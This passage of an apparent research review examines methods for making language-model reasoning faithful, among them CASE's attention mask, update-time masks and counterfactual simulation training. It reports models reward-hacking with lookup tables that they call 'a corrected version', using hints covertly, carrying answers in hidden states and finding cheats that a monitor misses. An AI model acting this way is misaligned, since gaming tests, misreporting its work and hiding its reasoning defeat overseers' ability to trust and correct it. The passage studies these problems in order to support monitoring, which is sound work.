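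For comparison, the researchers trained an unrestricted variant that could also read the question when it answered, so its reward used $p_\theta(y \mid z, x)$. The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The last column gives how much more accuracy the restricted model lost than the unrestricted one when the researchers damaged the reasoning.

| Task | Before training | Answers from reasoning only | Can also read the question | Extra loss from damage |
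|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 points |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 points |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 points |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 8.9 points |

The large rise from the first column is weak evidence for the method. Guessing would get about 25% on MMLU, more than the model got before training, and in Wang and colleagues' tests an untreated Llama 3.1 8B got 86.2% on ARC-Challenge. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the model learning to work within this unusual format. The unrestricted variant is a more useful comparison. Closing the path lowered the average score by 3.6 points, with most of the drop on MMLU. On GSM8K, a version trained without the $\nabla_\theta R$ part reached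 62.2%, so the gap there may be due more to the training recipe than to the missing question.

The damage tests support the claim that the restricted model depends more on its reasoning, but some of the difference follows from the design. If the damage removes all the reasoning, the restricted model has nothing left to read, while the unrestricted one still has the question. In another experiment, the models read the start of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens of reasoning and predicted the text that followed. The restricted model lost 0.235 more log-probability than the unrestricted one when the researchers damaged 20% of the reasoning, and 0.981 more when they damaged all of it. The 20% result is better evidence because the restricted model still had most of its reasoning intact.

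The exception in the table is adding fifteen numbers, which is hard to do in one step. The unrestricted model seems to have needed its running totals as much as the restricted one did, since replacing a fifth of the characters made about half the correct answers wrong in both models. Closing the direct path adds little where a task already forces the model to use its steps, which fits the pattern Yu and colleagues found with outcome rewards.

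Viteri and colleagues also tested whether other models could use Llama's reasoning. As training went on, its reasoning on GSM8K made the correct answers more likely for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 too. GPT-2 is an old and weak model that could hardly decode a hidden message, so this is good evidence against a private code. It is weaker evidence that the steps matter, because the samples of trained reasoning in the paper also state the answer, and a model could do well on the two described here by only copying the last number. One adds up the fifteen numbers correctly, states "The answer is 761", and then trails off in a remark with no more numbers. The other repeats that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and ends with the difference of 108 pounds.

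The samples show two ways around the restriction. The model can restate the question in its reasoning, or it can find the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning that happens to support it. Viteri and colleagues think the length limit and the penalty make the second unlikely, but they claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it is fully faithful. A reader can still usefully check whether the written steps justify the total.

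### How CASE closes the path

CASE trains the model on altered data and leaves the question in place, but stops the answer from reading it. Wang and colleagues also write their condition for a faithful chain, $p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$, as a statement of conditional independence:

$$Y \perp Z \mid X.$$

They considered training the model to answer from X alone from the start, and decided against it because it might lead to poor reasoning that simply reveals the answer. Instead they use four sets of examples for ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

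| Set | Question | Reasoning | Answer | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | original, z | correct, x | correct, y | reasoning and answer |
| B, altered reasoning | original, z | altered, x′ | the wrong answer it supports, y′ | answer only |
| C, misleading cue | with a cue, z′ | correct, x | correct, y | answer only |
| D, no question | removed, ∅ | correct, x | correct, y | answer only |

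DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, wrote the reasoning for sets A and B. The cue in set C is a sentence saying that an MIT professor believes in one of the wrong answers. The total loss adds up one term for each thing the model has to learn, averaged over the examples:

$$-\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(y \mid z, x) - \log p(y' \mid z, x') - \log p(y \mid z', x) - \log p(y \mid \varnothing, x).$$

Only set A teaches the model to write reasoning, because training it to write the reasoning in set B would teach it to argue for wrong answers. The reasoning in set C comes from a prompt without the cue, so the model learns to ignore the professor's opinion when it already has sound reasoning. But it gets no practice at writing sound reasoning when the prompt includes that opinion. This gap matters because hints often affect the answer by influencing the reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava found.

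Wang and colleagues connect the losses to mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable tells about another. For set D they prove that

$$I(X; Y) \geq H(Y) + E[\log p(y \mid \varnothing, x)],$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the reasoning. The proof uses the fact that a predictor's average loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. Reducing the loss on set D raises the right-hand side. They connect set B in a similar way to $I(X; Y \mid Z)$, which should be high, and set C to $I(Y; Z \mid X)$, which should be low. But the information on the left of the inequality belongs to the training data, and training the model does not change it. A better predictor only brings the right-hand side closer to that fixed amount. The mathematics gives a reason to choose these losses, but whether the trained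 model follows its reasoning is a matter for experiment.

The other half of CASE is the attention mask. A language model reads earlier text through attention: at each position it gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights, and collects information in proportion to the weights. For position *i* reading position *j*, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(A_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(A_{ik})}.$$

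When the model writes its answer, CASE sets $A_{ij} = -\infty$ for every question position *j* in every layer, so the attention weights on the question become zero. The mask doesn't apply while the model writes its reasoning, because the reasoning has to use the question.

Wang and colleagues tested CASE on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They combine four tests (filler tokens, early answering, the indirect effect and the direct effect) into one faithfulness score, the geometric mean

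$$\sqrt[4]{FT \times EA \times CIE \times (1 - CDE)}.$$

The formula uses 1 − CDE because CDE, the direct effect, should be low. Each cell below gives the combined score before and after CASE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.165 → 0.646 (92.2% → 94.4%) | 0.279 → 0.637 (96.4% → 96.6%) | 0.401 → 0.674 (85.6% → 87.4%) |
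| ARC-Challenge | 0.297 → 0.650 (86.2% → 86.8%) | 0.332 → 0.611 (91.8% → 90.8%) | 0.467 → 0.688 (72.8% → 74.8%) |
| StrategyQA | 0.543 → 0.723 (60.8% → 76.6%) | 0.598 → 0.700 (74.0% → 78.2%) | 0.631 → 0.727 (60.8% → 62.8%) |
| LogiQA | 0.563 → 0.700 (45.0% → 52.8%) | 0.542 → 0.708 (52.0% → 54.6%) | 0.692 → 0.759 (26.0% → 42.8%) |

CASE had the highest combined score in all twelve settings, on average 37% above the best alternative in each. The alternatives included FRODO, *FoCus* and Tanneru and colleagues' fine-tuning. Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve settings. CASE took 4.55 seconds per question, compared with 3.14 for the untreated model and 13.71 for FRODO, which needs two models.

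One of the paper's examples shows the fault that CASE is meant to fix. The question asks what students can learn just from looking at two fossils from different rock layers. The *FoCus* model reasoned that they could learn the relative age but not the exact age, but then chose "the exact age of the fossils". The CASE model reasoned that fossils reveal something about the time and environment in which the organisms lived, and correctly chose the environment.

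### What the mask contributes

Wang and colleagues also tested the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy:

| | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect (low is good) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
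| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The mask alone accounts for 0.462 of the total rise of 0.481, and training adds the remaining 0.019. A geometric mean responds most to its lowest components. The indirect effect was already near its maximum, so almost all of the improvement comes from the filler-token and early-answering components.

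The appendix shows that the mask was on during the tests, which matters for interpreting those two scores. On StrategyQA, Wang and colleagues varied how much of the question the mask hid. Every score equals the training-only version's when the mask hides nothing and the full method's when it hides 80%.

Part of the gain therefore follows directly from the mask. In the filler test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, an untreated model can still read the question, and on ARC-Easy it kept its answer 96% of the time. With the mask on, the model can read neither the reasoning nor the question, so it mostly has to guess. In the mask-only row, the model has exactly the same weights as the untreated one, so it has learned nothing new about using its reasoning, but its filler score is almost fifteen times as high.

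The score is accurate for CASE as people will use it, because the mask will be on and the system's answers do then depend more on the text between the question and the answer. But nearly any model would score well on these two tests with its question hidden, so the scores can't show that CASE taught the model to rely on its reasoning.

Accuracy is better evidence, since hiding the question could easily have ruined it. Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy did not fall, which suggests that its reasoning and the answer options together usually contained enough information to answer correctly. For the DeepSeek model, the mask alone lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 80.8% on ARC-Easy and from 72.8% to 66.6% on ARC-Challenge, and adding the training raised it to 87.4% and 74.8%. The DeepSeek results are the best argument for combining the two methods. The mask forces the answer to come from somewhere other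 than the question, and the training helps the model answer well under that restriction.

### What gets past the mask

For each token that a model reads or writes, it computes a long list of numbers in every layer, called a hidden state. When the model processes later tokens, it uses these hidden states rather than the earlier words. Since the question is in the model's context while it writes its reasoning, the hidden states for the reasoning tokens can contain information about the question that the written reasoning doesn't express.

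Wang and colleagues say so openly. What they prove for the mask is

$$p(y \mid z, h_X) = p(y \mid h_X),$$

where $h_X$ stands for the states at the reasoning positions. Their definition of faithfulness has the written text x in that place. They regard information that travels through these states as part of the reasoning. For someone who wants to inspect a model by reading its reasoning, that is too generous, because a model could work out the answer from the question, store it in the states behind some innocuous sentence, and read it from there.

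Models can store information in their internal states that doesn't appear in their text. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarise blocks of their own reasoning and then discard the blocks. The researchers placed a five-digit passcode in a block. The summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode, but a small network that read the states behind the summary recovered the digits with 60–70% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the information also reached later summaries, which the model wrote after it had discarded the block.

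The hidden information can include the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tested this by saving the states from a model's reasoning on GSM8K problems and inserting them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer without reasoning. The later *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that states from the reasoning can recover the correct answer even when the written reasoning ends in a wrong one.

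Information about the question can also reach the answer through the options, without passing through the reasoning. The proof assumes that the mask covers the whole instruction, but in the experiments it covered only the question. In multiple-choice tasks, the model could still attend to the options when it answered, because it needs them to choose a letter. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the options come after the question, so the model can use the question when it computes the states for each option. Those states could record which option is best before the model writes any reasoning. Putting the options before the question would close this route, since a position can only attend to what precedes it.

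The filler test gives a rough estimate of how much information about the question still reaches the answer when the mask hides the question. With dots in place of the reasoning, that information can pass only through the options and the dots. The dots may carry some of it, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) read task information from the states behind fixed, meaningless text. On ARC-Easy, Llama with CASE kept its original answer in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for a blind guess among four options. Some of that difference must come from options that look right without the question. These two routes therefore seem to carry little information, at least in a model that was not trained to use them. Training a model with the mask on and rewarding correct answers would encourage it to use them.

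Deleting the question is a stricter test than masking it, because the states can then carry over no information from the question. Wang and colleagues had the CASE-trained Llama read its reasoning afresh without the question. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8% on ARC-Easy and from 86.8% to 85.6% on ARC-Challenge, where the difference was six questions in 500. The written text was therefore nearly always enough for the model to answer.

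The combined score on ARC-Easy, however, was higher with the mask (0.646) than with deletion (0.374). Wang and colleagues conclude that masking is better because it preserves the states the model formed while it could see the question. But deletion comes closer to their own definition of faithfulness, so a good measure should not score it so much lower. One of the component scores is also hard to explain. Swapping the question changed 0.2% of the answers with the mask and 20.2% with deletion, although a model can't respond to a change in a question it never sees. Perhaps the new questions came with new options, but then the masked model should have responded to them too.

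### True-or-false questions

The mask works less well on StrategyQA. It covers only 80% of the question's tokens, because a model has to know which statement it is judging to answer "true" or "false". With the mask and the training together, the direct effect rose from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen, and fell only for the DeepSeek model, from 0.224 to 0.178. Separate tests show that the mask caused the increases, since adding it raised the direct effect in all three models, with or without the training. Training alone lowered the effect to 0.226 for Llama, 0.172 for Qwen and 0.082 for the DeepSeek model.

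The effect grows as the mask covers more of the question. These are the figures for Llama after CASE training:

| Share of the question hidden | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Indirect effect | Direct effect (low is good) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 0.326 | 0.992 | 0.226 | 0.486 |
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.415 | 0.966 | 0.178 | 0.539 |
| 40% | 73.8% | 0.738 | 0.940 | 0.244 | 0.692 |
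| 80% | 76.6% | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.480 | 0.723 |
| 100% | 71.4% | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.654 |

Between 0% and 80%, both of the tests that swap in a new question or new reasoning got worse, and the combined score still rose by almost half, because filler tokens and early answering improved so much. (The accuracy of 76.6% is probably a little lucky, as it was the highest of eleven settings, and the models with 70% and 90% hidden got 73.0% and 73.8%.)

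Swapping the question should make no difference when all of it is hidden, but 65% of the answers changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of what it has to judge. That would make its answers unstable, but guessing "true" or "false" at random would change only about half of them. Either the new question affected the answer through the states at the reasoning positions, or the model often gave no valid answer, which the formula counts as a change. Invalid answers probably also explain the filler scores on this task. After CASE, replacing Qwen's reasoning with dots changed 99.8% of its answers, far more than guessing would.

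Even a real direct effect isn't always a fault. Suppose the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the reasoning is that a pear is less dense than water, so the right answer is no. If the experimenter changes the question to whether a pear would float, the same reasoning supports yes. A model that follows its reasoning faithfully should change its answer, but it would score worse on the direct-effect test for doing so.

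### Instructions that the answer needs

The pear example illustrates a wider problem with closing the path, because some parts of a prompt are supposed to affect the answer directly. A user may want the answer in French, in a single word or as JSON, and the model can't infer this from the density of pears. If the model can't read such instructions when it answers, it has to copy them into its reasoning first, and Kwon and colleagues' tests showed how often models ignore format rules while they reason.

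Wang and colleagues' exceptions for the options and for part of a true-or-false question are a practical answer to this. One could make them more principled by splitting the instruction into the content that should decide the answer, $z_c$, and the rules for expressing it, $z_f$, and asking only that

$$p(y \mid z_c, z_f, x) = p(y \mid z_f, x).$$

The mask would then hide $z_c$ and leave $z_f$ visible. The split is easy for a sum with a request to answer in French, but harder for the pear question, because the word "sink" both states the problem and determines what "yes" means. The reasoning could avoid this by ending with a full statement, such as "a pear would not sink", for the answer to repeat.

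The method would have more difficulty with longer answers. Wang and colleagues tested it only on tasks where the answer was an option or a verdict of true or false. A translation, a summary or a correction to a computer program has to stay close to the wording of the prompt, so a model that couldn't read the prompt while answering would first have to copy most of it into its reasoning. The mask would then hide the original prompt but not the copy.

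Closing the path also doesn't stop a cue from changing the reasoning. If the MIT professor's opinion leads the model to argue for B, the answer B follows from the reasoning, and the mask has no effect on it. Keeping the cue away from the reasoning, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with separate contexts, would help more, though it lowered accuracy.

These difficulties matter most on tasks where rereading the prompt helps the model answer. For short answers to self-contained questions, the results with the question deleted are encouraging, because a small model can write reasoning that is nearly sufficient by itself. For other tasks, it may be better to let the model read the prompt while answering in normal use, and to block the direct path from prompt to answer only during training updates, as Jia and colleagues do with a similar mask.

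## The view that only learning should be kept off the direct path

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues proposed a middle course that changes only how the model learns and leaves the prompt available when people use the model. If a model earns reward by copying a hint from the prompt straight into its answer, an ordinary update makes that copying more likely. Their method is meant to keep the update from reinforcing it.

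Unlike CASE, the proposal needs no mask in ordinary use and no worked solutions from a stronger model, since the model learns from its own attempts. It also has a more limited aim than CASE, which is only to stop training from strengthening the direct path. GPT-3.5 could already add six-digit numbers without using its steps, and a model like that would probably keep the ability.

### Where the update happens

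Jia and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then runs the network on each finished response again to compute the probability of every token, and adjusts the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

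If three of eight attempts at a sum are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. Leaving aside the limits that GRPO puts on the size of a step, a response with advantage *a* moves the weights θ in the direction

$$a\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid z) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid z, x)\big].$$

The part with $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ trains the model to write the reasoning, and the part with $p_\theta(y \mid z, x)$ trains it to give the answer. The second part can strengthen the direct path because it conditions the answer on the instruction $z$ as well as on the reasoning $x$.

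All four of Jia and colleagues' interventions act during this update. The model generates its responses with access to the full prompt, and the rewards and advantages are computed as usual.

### Four ways to change the update

The simplest method is the update mask, which applies the same rule as CASE's mask, $A_{ij} = -\infty$ for every answer position *i* and prompt position *j*, but only when the network processes a response again for the update. The model therefore learns to make the answer likely from the reasoning without attending to the prompt.

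With the gradient mask, the answer still reads the prompt during the update, but the program doesn't let the model learn through that connection. Write $v_j$ for the information that attention collects from position *j*, and sg for "stop gradient", an operation that leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when the program works out how to adjust the weights. An answer position then receives

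$$\sum_{j \notin Z} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \mathrm{sg}\Big(\sum_{j \in Z} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big).$$

The sum has the same value as before. The update can change how the answer uses the reasoning, but corrections don't pass back through the answer's attention to the prompt.

Jia and colleagues call another intervention the CoT gradient, after "chain of thought". A language model uses the same weights at every position, so the ordinary gradient is a sum of contributions $g_i$, one from the computation at each position. The CoT gradient keeps only the contributions from the reasoning:

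$$\sum_{i} g_i \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{i \in X} g_i.$$

Nothing changes in what the model reads or computes. The model just doesn't learn from what happened at the prompt and answer positions.

FACT, the last of the four, makes the prompt less dependable during the update. It borrows a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and FACT shifts the prompt's embeddings $e_Z$ slightly in the direction that most increases the loss L:

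$$e_Z' = e_Z + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{e_Z} L\big).$$

The size of the shift, ε, was 0.05 for the smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. Such a shift should disrupt an answer that relies on reading one number from the prompt more than an answer that repeats a number from the reasoning. But the reasoning positions also read the shifted prompt, so FACT targets the direct path less precisely than the masks do.

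These methods should make hints appear in the reasoning, even though none of them rewards the model for mentioning a hint. Suppose a prompt for 625126 + 542611 contains the hint 1167737. One response rambles in its reasoning and copies the hint into its answer, while another states 1167737 in its reasoning and repeats it in its answer. Both earn the full reward, so an ordinary update strengthens both behaviors. Under the update mask, the hint isn't visible from the answer positions, so the model mainly gets practice at repeating numbers from its reasoning. If that becomes the more dependable way to get the answer right, responses with the number in the reasoning will earn more reward, and the model will write it there more often.

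A weakness of this explanation is that the weights are shared, so training the model to copy a number from its reasoning may also make it better at copying one from the prompt. Only experiments can settle whether the separation holds.

### The cost of long texts

For a text of *s* tokens, attention compares up to *s*² pairs of positions. Efficient software makes this practical by never storing the whole table of scores. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) describes how the widely used FlashAttention-2 computes the scores in small blocks held in fast memory. This removes the memory bottleneck but leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. The update mask and the gradient mask both have to alter the attention structure, which this software handles poorly, so they lose much of the saving.

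A full table is manageable for short texts. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the prompt and response together could have up to 1,024 tokens, so a full table has about one million entries for each attention unit in each layer. In the code experiment the limit was 2,816 tokens, or about eight million entries. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on competition maths with up to 11,024 tokens, or about 122 million entries. They found both masks infeasible in that experiment and compared only the CoT gradient with ordinary training.

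The masks therefore failed more because of the length of the text than because of the size of the model. Jia and colleagues ran both masks on a 12-billion-parameter model in the code experiment, where the texts were shorter. They did all their training on one machine with four Nvidia H200 processors, and a large developer would have more hardware.

Better software may also help. *Flex Attention* (2024) presents a tool that lets programmers define their own masks in a few lines of code. On common kinds of attention, the tool reached 0.68 to 1.43 times the performance of FlashAttention-2. The update mask is an ordinary mask, so a tool like this could plausibly handle it. The gradient mask is harder because it treats the same connection differently when the network computes and when it learns.

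The CoT gradient and FACT scale better and don't need a special attention structure, though FACT has to compute an extra gradient to find its worst-case shift. Jia and colleagues warn that both complicate the training code and may behave differently with other architectures, text lengths and optimisers.

### Hints that are usually right

The first experiment used a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and a large collection of generated maths problems. Each prompt contained a hint giving a value for the answer, and 75% of the hints in training were correct. A model that always copied the hint would get about 75% of the problems right without doing any maths.

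Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to do much of that. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, and it followed wrong hints more often as training went on. The hint's number seldom appeared in its reasoning. A model of this size can hide a shortcut. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to use hints without mentioning them. It got 98% of multiple-choice questions right with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint.

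All four interventions made the hint's number appear much more often in the reasoning. Most of the models still ended near 75% accuracy, which suggests that they kept using the hints. But when the hint was wrong, the CoT gradient model was considerably more accurate than the others, so it must sometimes have worked out the answer itself.

Jia and colleagues counted the hint as mentioned whenever the reasoning contained its value, which is a weak standard. When the hint is correct, its value is also the right answer, so reasoning that ignored the hint and did the sum properly would contain it too. Even when the hint is a wrong value, such as 40, a model that writes "so the answer is 40" before answering 40 has mentioned the hint without admitting that it came from the prompt. The measure shows that the answer's number appeared in the reasoning, but not that the model named the hint as the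 cause of its answer.

A further test checks whether the number in the reasoning mattered. The researchers changed the hint's value in the prompt, or else in the reasoning, by flipping its sign, doubling it or putting in a random number. They measured how far each change moved the probabilities of the answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and combined the two results:

$$\frac{|KL_X| - |KL_Z|}{|KL_X| + |KL_Z|}.$$

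If a change in the reasoning moves the answer by 0.3 and the same change in the prompt moves it by 0.1, the score is 0.5. A score of −1 means that only the change in the prompt affected the answer.

Under ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative for all three kinds of change. With the CoT gradient and both masks, it stayed near zero or above. FACT improved on ordinary training, but less evenly. These scores are the best evidence from the arithmetic experiment, because changing a number that the model wrote but did not use would not change its answer.

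However, a score near zero still leaves a good deal of direct influence, because it means that the copy of the hint in the prompt affected the answer about as much as the copy in the reasoning did. When the reasoning doesn't contain the hint, there is no copy there to change, so the low scores from ordinary training may partly be another measure of how seldom its model wrote the number down.

### Programs that store the test answers

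In the code experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs from programming contests. The reward depended only on passing the tests included in the prompt. Other tests, hidden from the model, showed whether it had really repaired the program.

This setup encourages reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Instead of fixing the fault, a model can write a lookup table that recognises each visible test and returns the stored result. In Jia and colleagues' example, the task is to check whether a small pattern occurs in a larger grid. The prompt contains eight tests and an instruction not to store the test inputs in a lookup table.

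The four-billion-parameter model learned to do so anyway, with every training method. The share of visible tests passed rose quickly to nearly 100%, while accuracy on the hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common as the visible-test score rose.

The reasoning differed between methods. A program checked how often a solution with a lookup table followed reasoning that also contained lookup code. This almost never happened after ordinary training. It happened much more often with the CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT, and most steadily with the CoT gradient. A language model judge, which looked for any clear sign of the shortcut and not just for matching code, gave the same ranking. According to the judge, the model trained with the CoT gradient disclosed the shortcut nearly every time it cheated. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern.

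In the printed example, the reasoning after ordinary training lists cases that the program might not handle, repeats itself many times and recommends sliding the small pattern across the grid, but the answer is a lookup table. After training with the CoT gradient, the update mask or FACT, the reasoning already contains the lookup table, but in all three cases the text describes it as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader who looks at the code instead of trusting the description can see what the model is about to do.

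A reader can catch this trick without the reasoning, because the lookup table is also in the answer. The result matters because it suggests that the model's strategy moved into the reasoning. It would matter more on a task where the answer, such as a single number or a recommendation, shows no sign of a trick.

The gradient mask failed here. With it, the reasoning disclosed the tables about as rarely as with ordinary training, and the judge found it becoming less transparent over time. Part of the reason may be that information from the prompt still reaches the answer while the network rereads the response. The gradient mask stops the model from learning to fetch that information better, but the later layers can still learn to use it better, and models can already copy text from the prompt before any of this training. The update mask removes the information, so the later layers can't learn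 to use it. This doesn't explain why the gradient mask did well on arithmetic, where the model also only had to copy.

The update mask has the same gap that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in CASE's mask, so training with it could in principle teach a model to pass the tests covertly through the hidden states at the reasoning positions. The lookup code in the reasoning suggests that this model mostly wrote the information down instead, which is easier.

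### Why the shortcut remains

These results are more encouraging for people who monitor models than for people who want models to stop cheating. This is because the interventions don't change the reward, so a lookup table still earns full marks and a copied hint is still right three times out of four. They change which way of getting the reward the model practises, and in most cases the model learned the same shortcut in a more visible form.

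Developers can also remove the shortcut by controlling where in the model it is learned. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new neurons to a model and use a monitor to flag responses that cheat. Flagged responses update only one of the sets, which the researchers delete after training. They tested this on Qwen3-8B with a number game in which the model returns both a solution and the program that tests it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor detected only the crudest way of cheating. When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model stopped using that trick and learned another, which it used in about 26% of attempts. With their method, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On a version of the game that allowed no cheating, its success rate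 was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

This is a stronger result than disclosure, but it depends on a monitor that catches at least some of the cheating, and on the undetected kinds being similar enough to the detected ones to disappear with them. Ward and colleagues also report that their method often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. Jia and colleagues need no monitor, since their methods depend on a token's position in the text, not on what the response does. The two approaches might work well together, though nobody seems to have tried combining them. A monitor has more to find when the reasoning contains the lookup table, and a monitor that only decides which neurons to update puts less pressure on the model to hide the table than one that lowers its reward.

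The evidence for the gains in disclosure is limited. All of it comes from one group, which used models of at most 12 billion parameters and very obvious shortcuts. The arithmetic and code runs also left out a common penalty for drifting away from the original model. That penalty discourages unusual reasoning, such as a lookup table in the middle of an explanation, so training that includes it might produce less disclosure.

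Neither Jia and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their methods with a mask at answer time, the comparison that would matter most for choosing a method. CASE, which uses such a mask, appeared two months later and was tested on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so the published figures can't be used to make the comparison. CASE offers the firmer guarantee on short questions, but the copying it requires would be a serious drawback on code repair. On that task, the update-time methods had about the same accuracy on the hidden tests as ordinary training, and the model could still read the program it was meant to repair.

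## The view that reasoning should be trained to disclose what moved the answer

In Jia and colleagues' code experiment, the trained models wrote their lookup tables into the reasoning but called them "a corrected version" of the program. Supporters of disclosure training would reward the model for also saying that the code only stores the test results.

Supporters of this view argue that people who inspect a model's reasoning usually want to know what the model would have done if part of the prompt had been different, such as whether it would still recommend a drug if the patient hadn't asked for it by name. Reasoning that lets them work this out is useful even if the model relied on bad evidence. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures to disclose such influences are hard or impossible to detect in one response. For example, if a prompt includes a professor's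 opinion, reasoning that never mentions it is misleading only if the opinion made a difference, and checking that requires a second run without the opinion. Training for disclosure therefore has to compare a model's responses to related prompts.

### Reasoning that lets an outsider predict the model

Hase and Potts turned this idea into a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training, or CST. In its main form it works as follows:

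1. A program makes two prompts from each question, one with a cue (z) and one without (z′).
2. The model answers both. Call its reasoning and answer to the cued prompt x and y, and its answer to the plain prompt y′.
3. A simulator, which is a second language model, reads z, x and y and predicts y′. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites x to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
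5. The model trains on faithful reasoning as good examples and unfaithful reasoning as bad ones. The program then collects new responses and repeats the process, for up to six rounds.

With a plus sign for the good example and a minus sign for the bad one, the loss is

$$-R \log p(x^+, y^+ \mid z) \;-\; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(x^-, y^- \mid z) + \epsilon\big).$$

The first term makes the good example more likely, and the second makes the bad one less likely. Here λ is 0.4, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. To set the weight R, the program also has the simulator predict y′ from the answer alone. R rises to 5 when adding the reasoning changes the prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

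In one of their examples, taken from an online forum, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it for the morning. The prompt ends with a cue in which the user suggests that the answer is no. The model answers yes without the cue and no with it.

Before training, the model writes that the act is minor and perhaps rude, but probably not unacceptable. It mentions that the user thinks the answer is no, but doesn't give that as a reason. After training, the model writes that the act is inconsiderate and that its own answer would be yes. It then adds "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. A simulator that reads this can tell that the answer would have been yes without the user's opinion. The model still follows the user's opinion, as it did before training.

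The method is meant to be neutral about which evidence the model uses, but whether it is depends on the weight R. A simulator that sees only the answer is mostly wrong when the cue has changed the answer, so those cases get the most weight. Training on them teaches the model both to admit the cue's influence and to follow the cue. Hase and Potts set R to 5 because that kept the cues' influence roughly constant in sufficiently large models, and they warn that a higher value can increase it.

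### How well the simulator's predictions improved

The main tests used GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, on questions with two options. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across SNLI, two sets of ethical questions and a set of law questions, the balanced detection score rose by 31 to 48 points. These figures are for cues used in training. Predictions from the answer alone stayed about as good as before, so the gain came from the reasoning. Accuracy usually changed by only one or two points.

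Prompting for faithful reasoning worked much less well than CST. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B, including one that defined faithfulness and one that asked for an exhaustive account. The best prompt explained the test, in which a simulator uses the model's reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. It raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort setting made almost no difference.

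They also compared the rewriting step with pure reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question eight times and learns only from its own attempts:

| | CST with rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a balanced detection score of 78% | 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
| Score on cues not used in training | 81% | about 67% |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

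The reason is probably the same as in Yu and colleagues' puzzles. An untrained model rarely writes that it is changing its answer to please someone, so reinforcement learning has few such statements to strengthen. Rewriting supplies them from the first round.

Before training, larger models were no better at disclosing what moved their answers. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35% on unfamiliar cues. After training, they scored 61% and 70% respectively, although a 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as Qwen3-235B.

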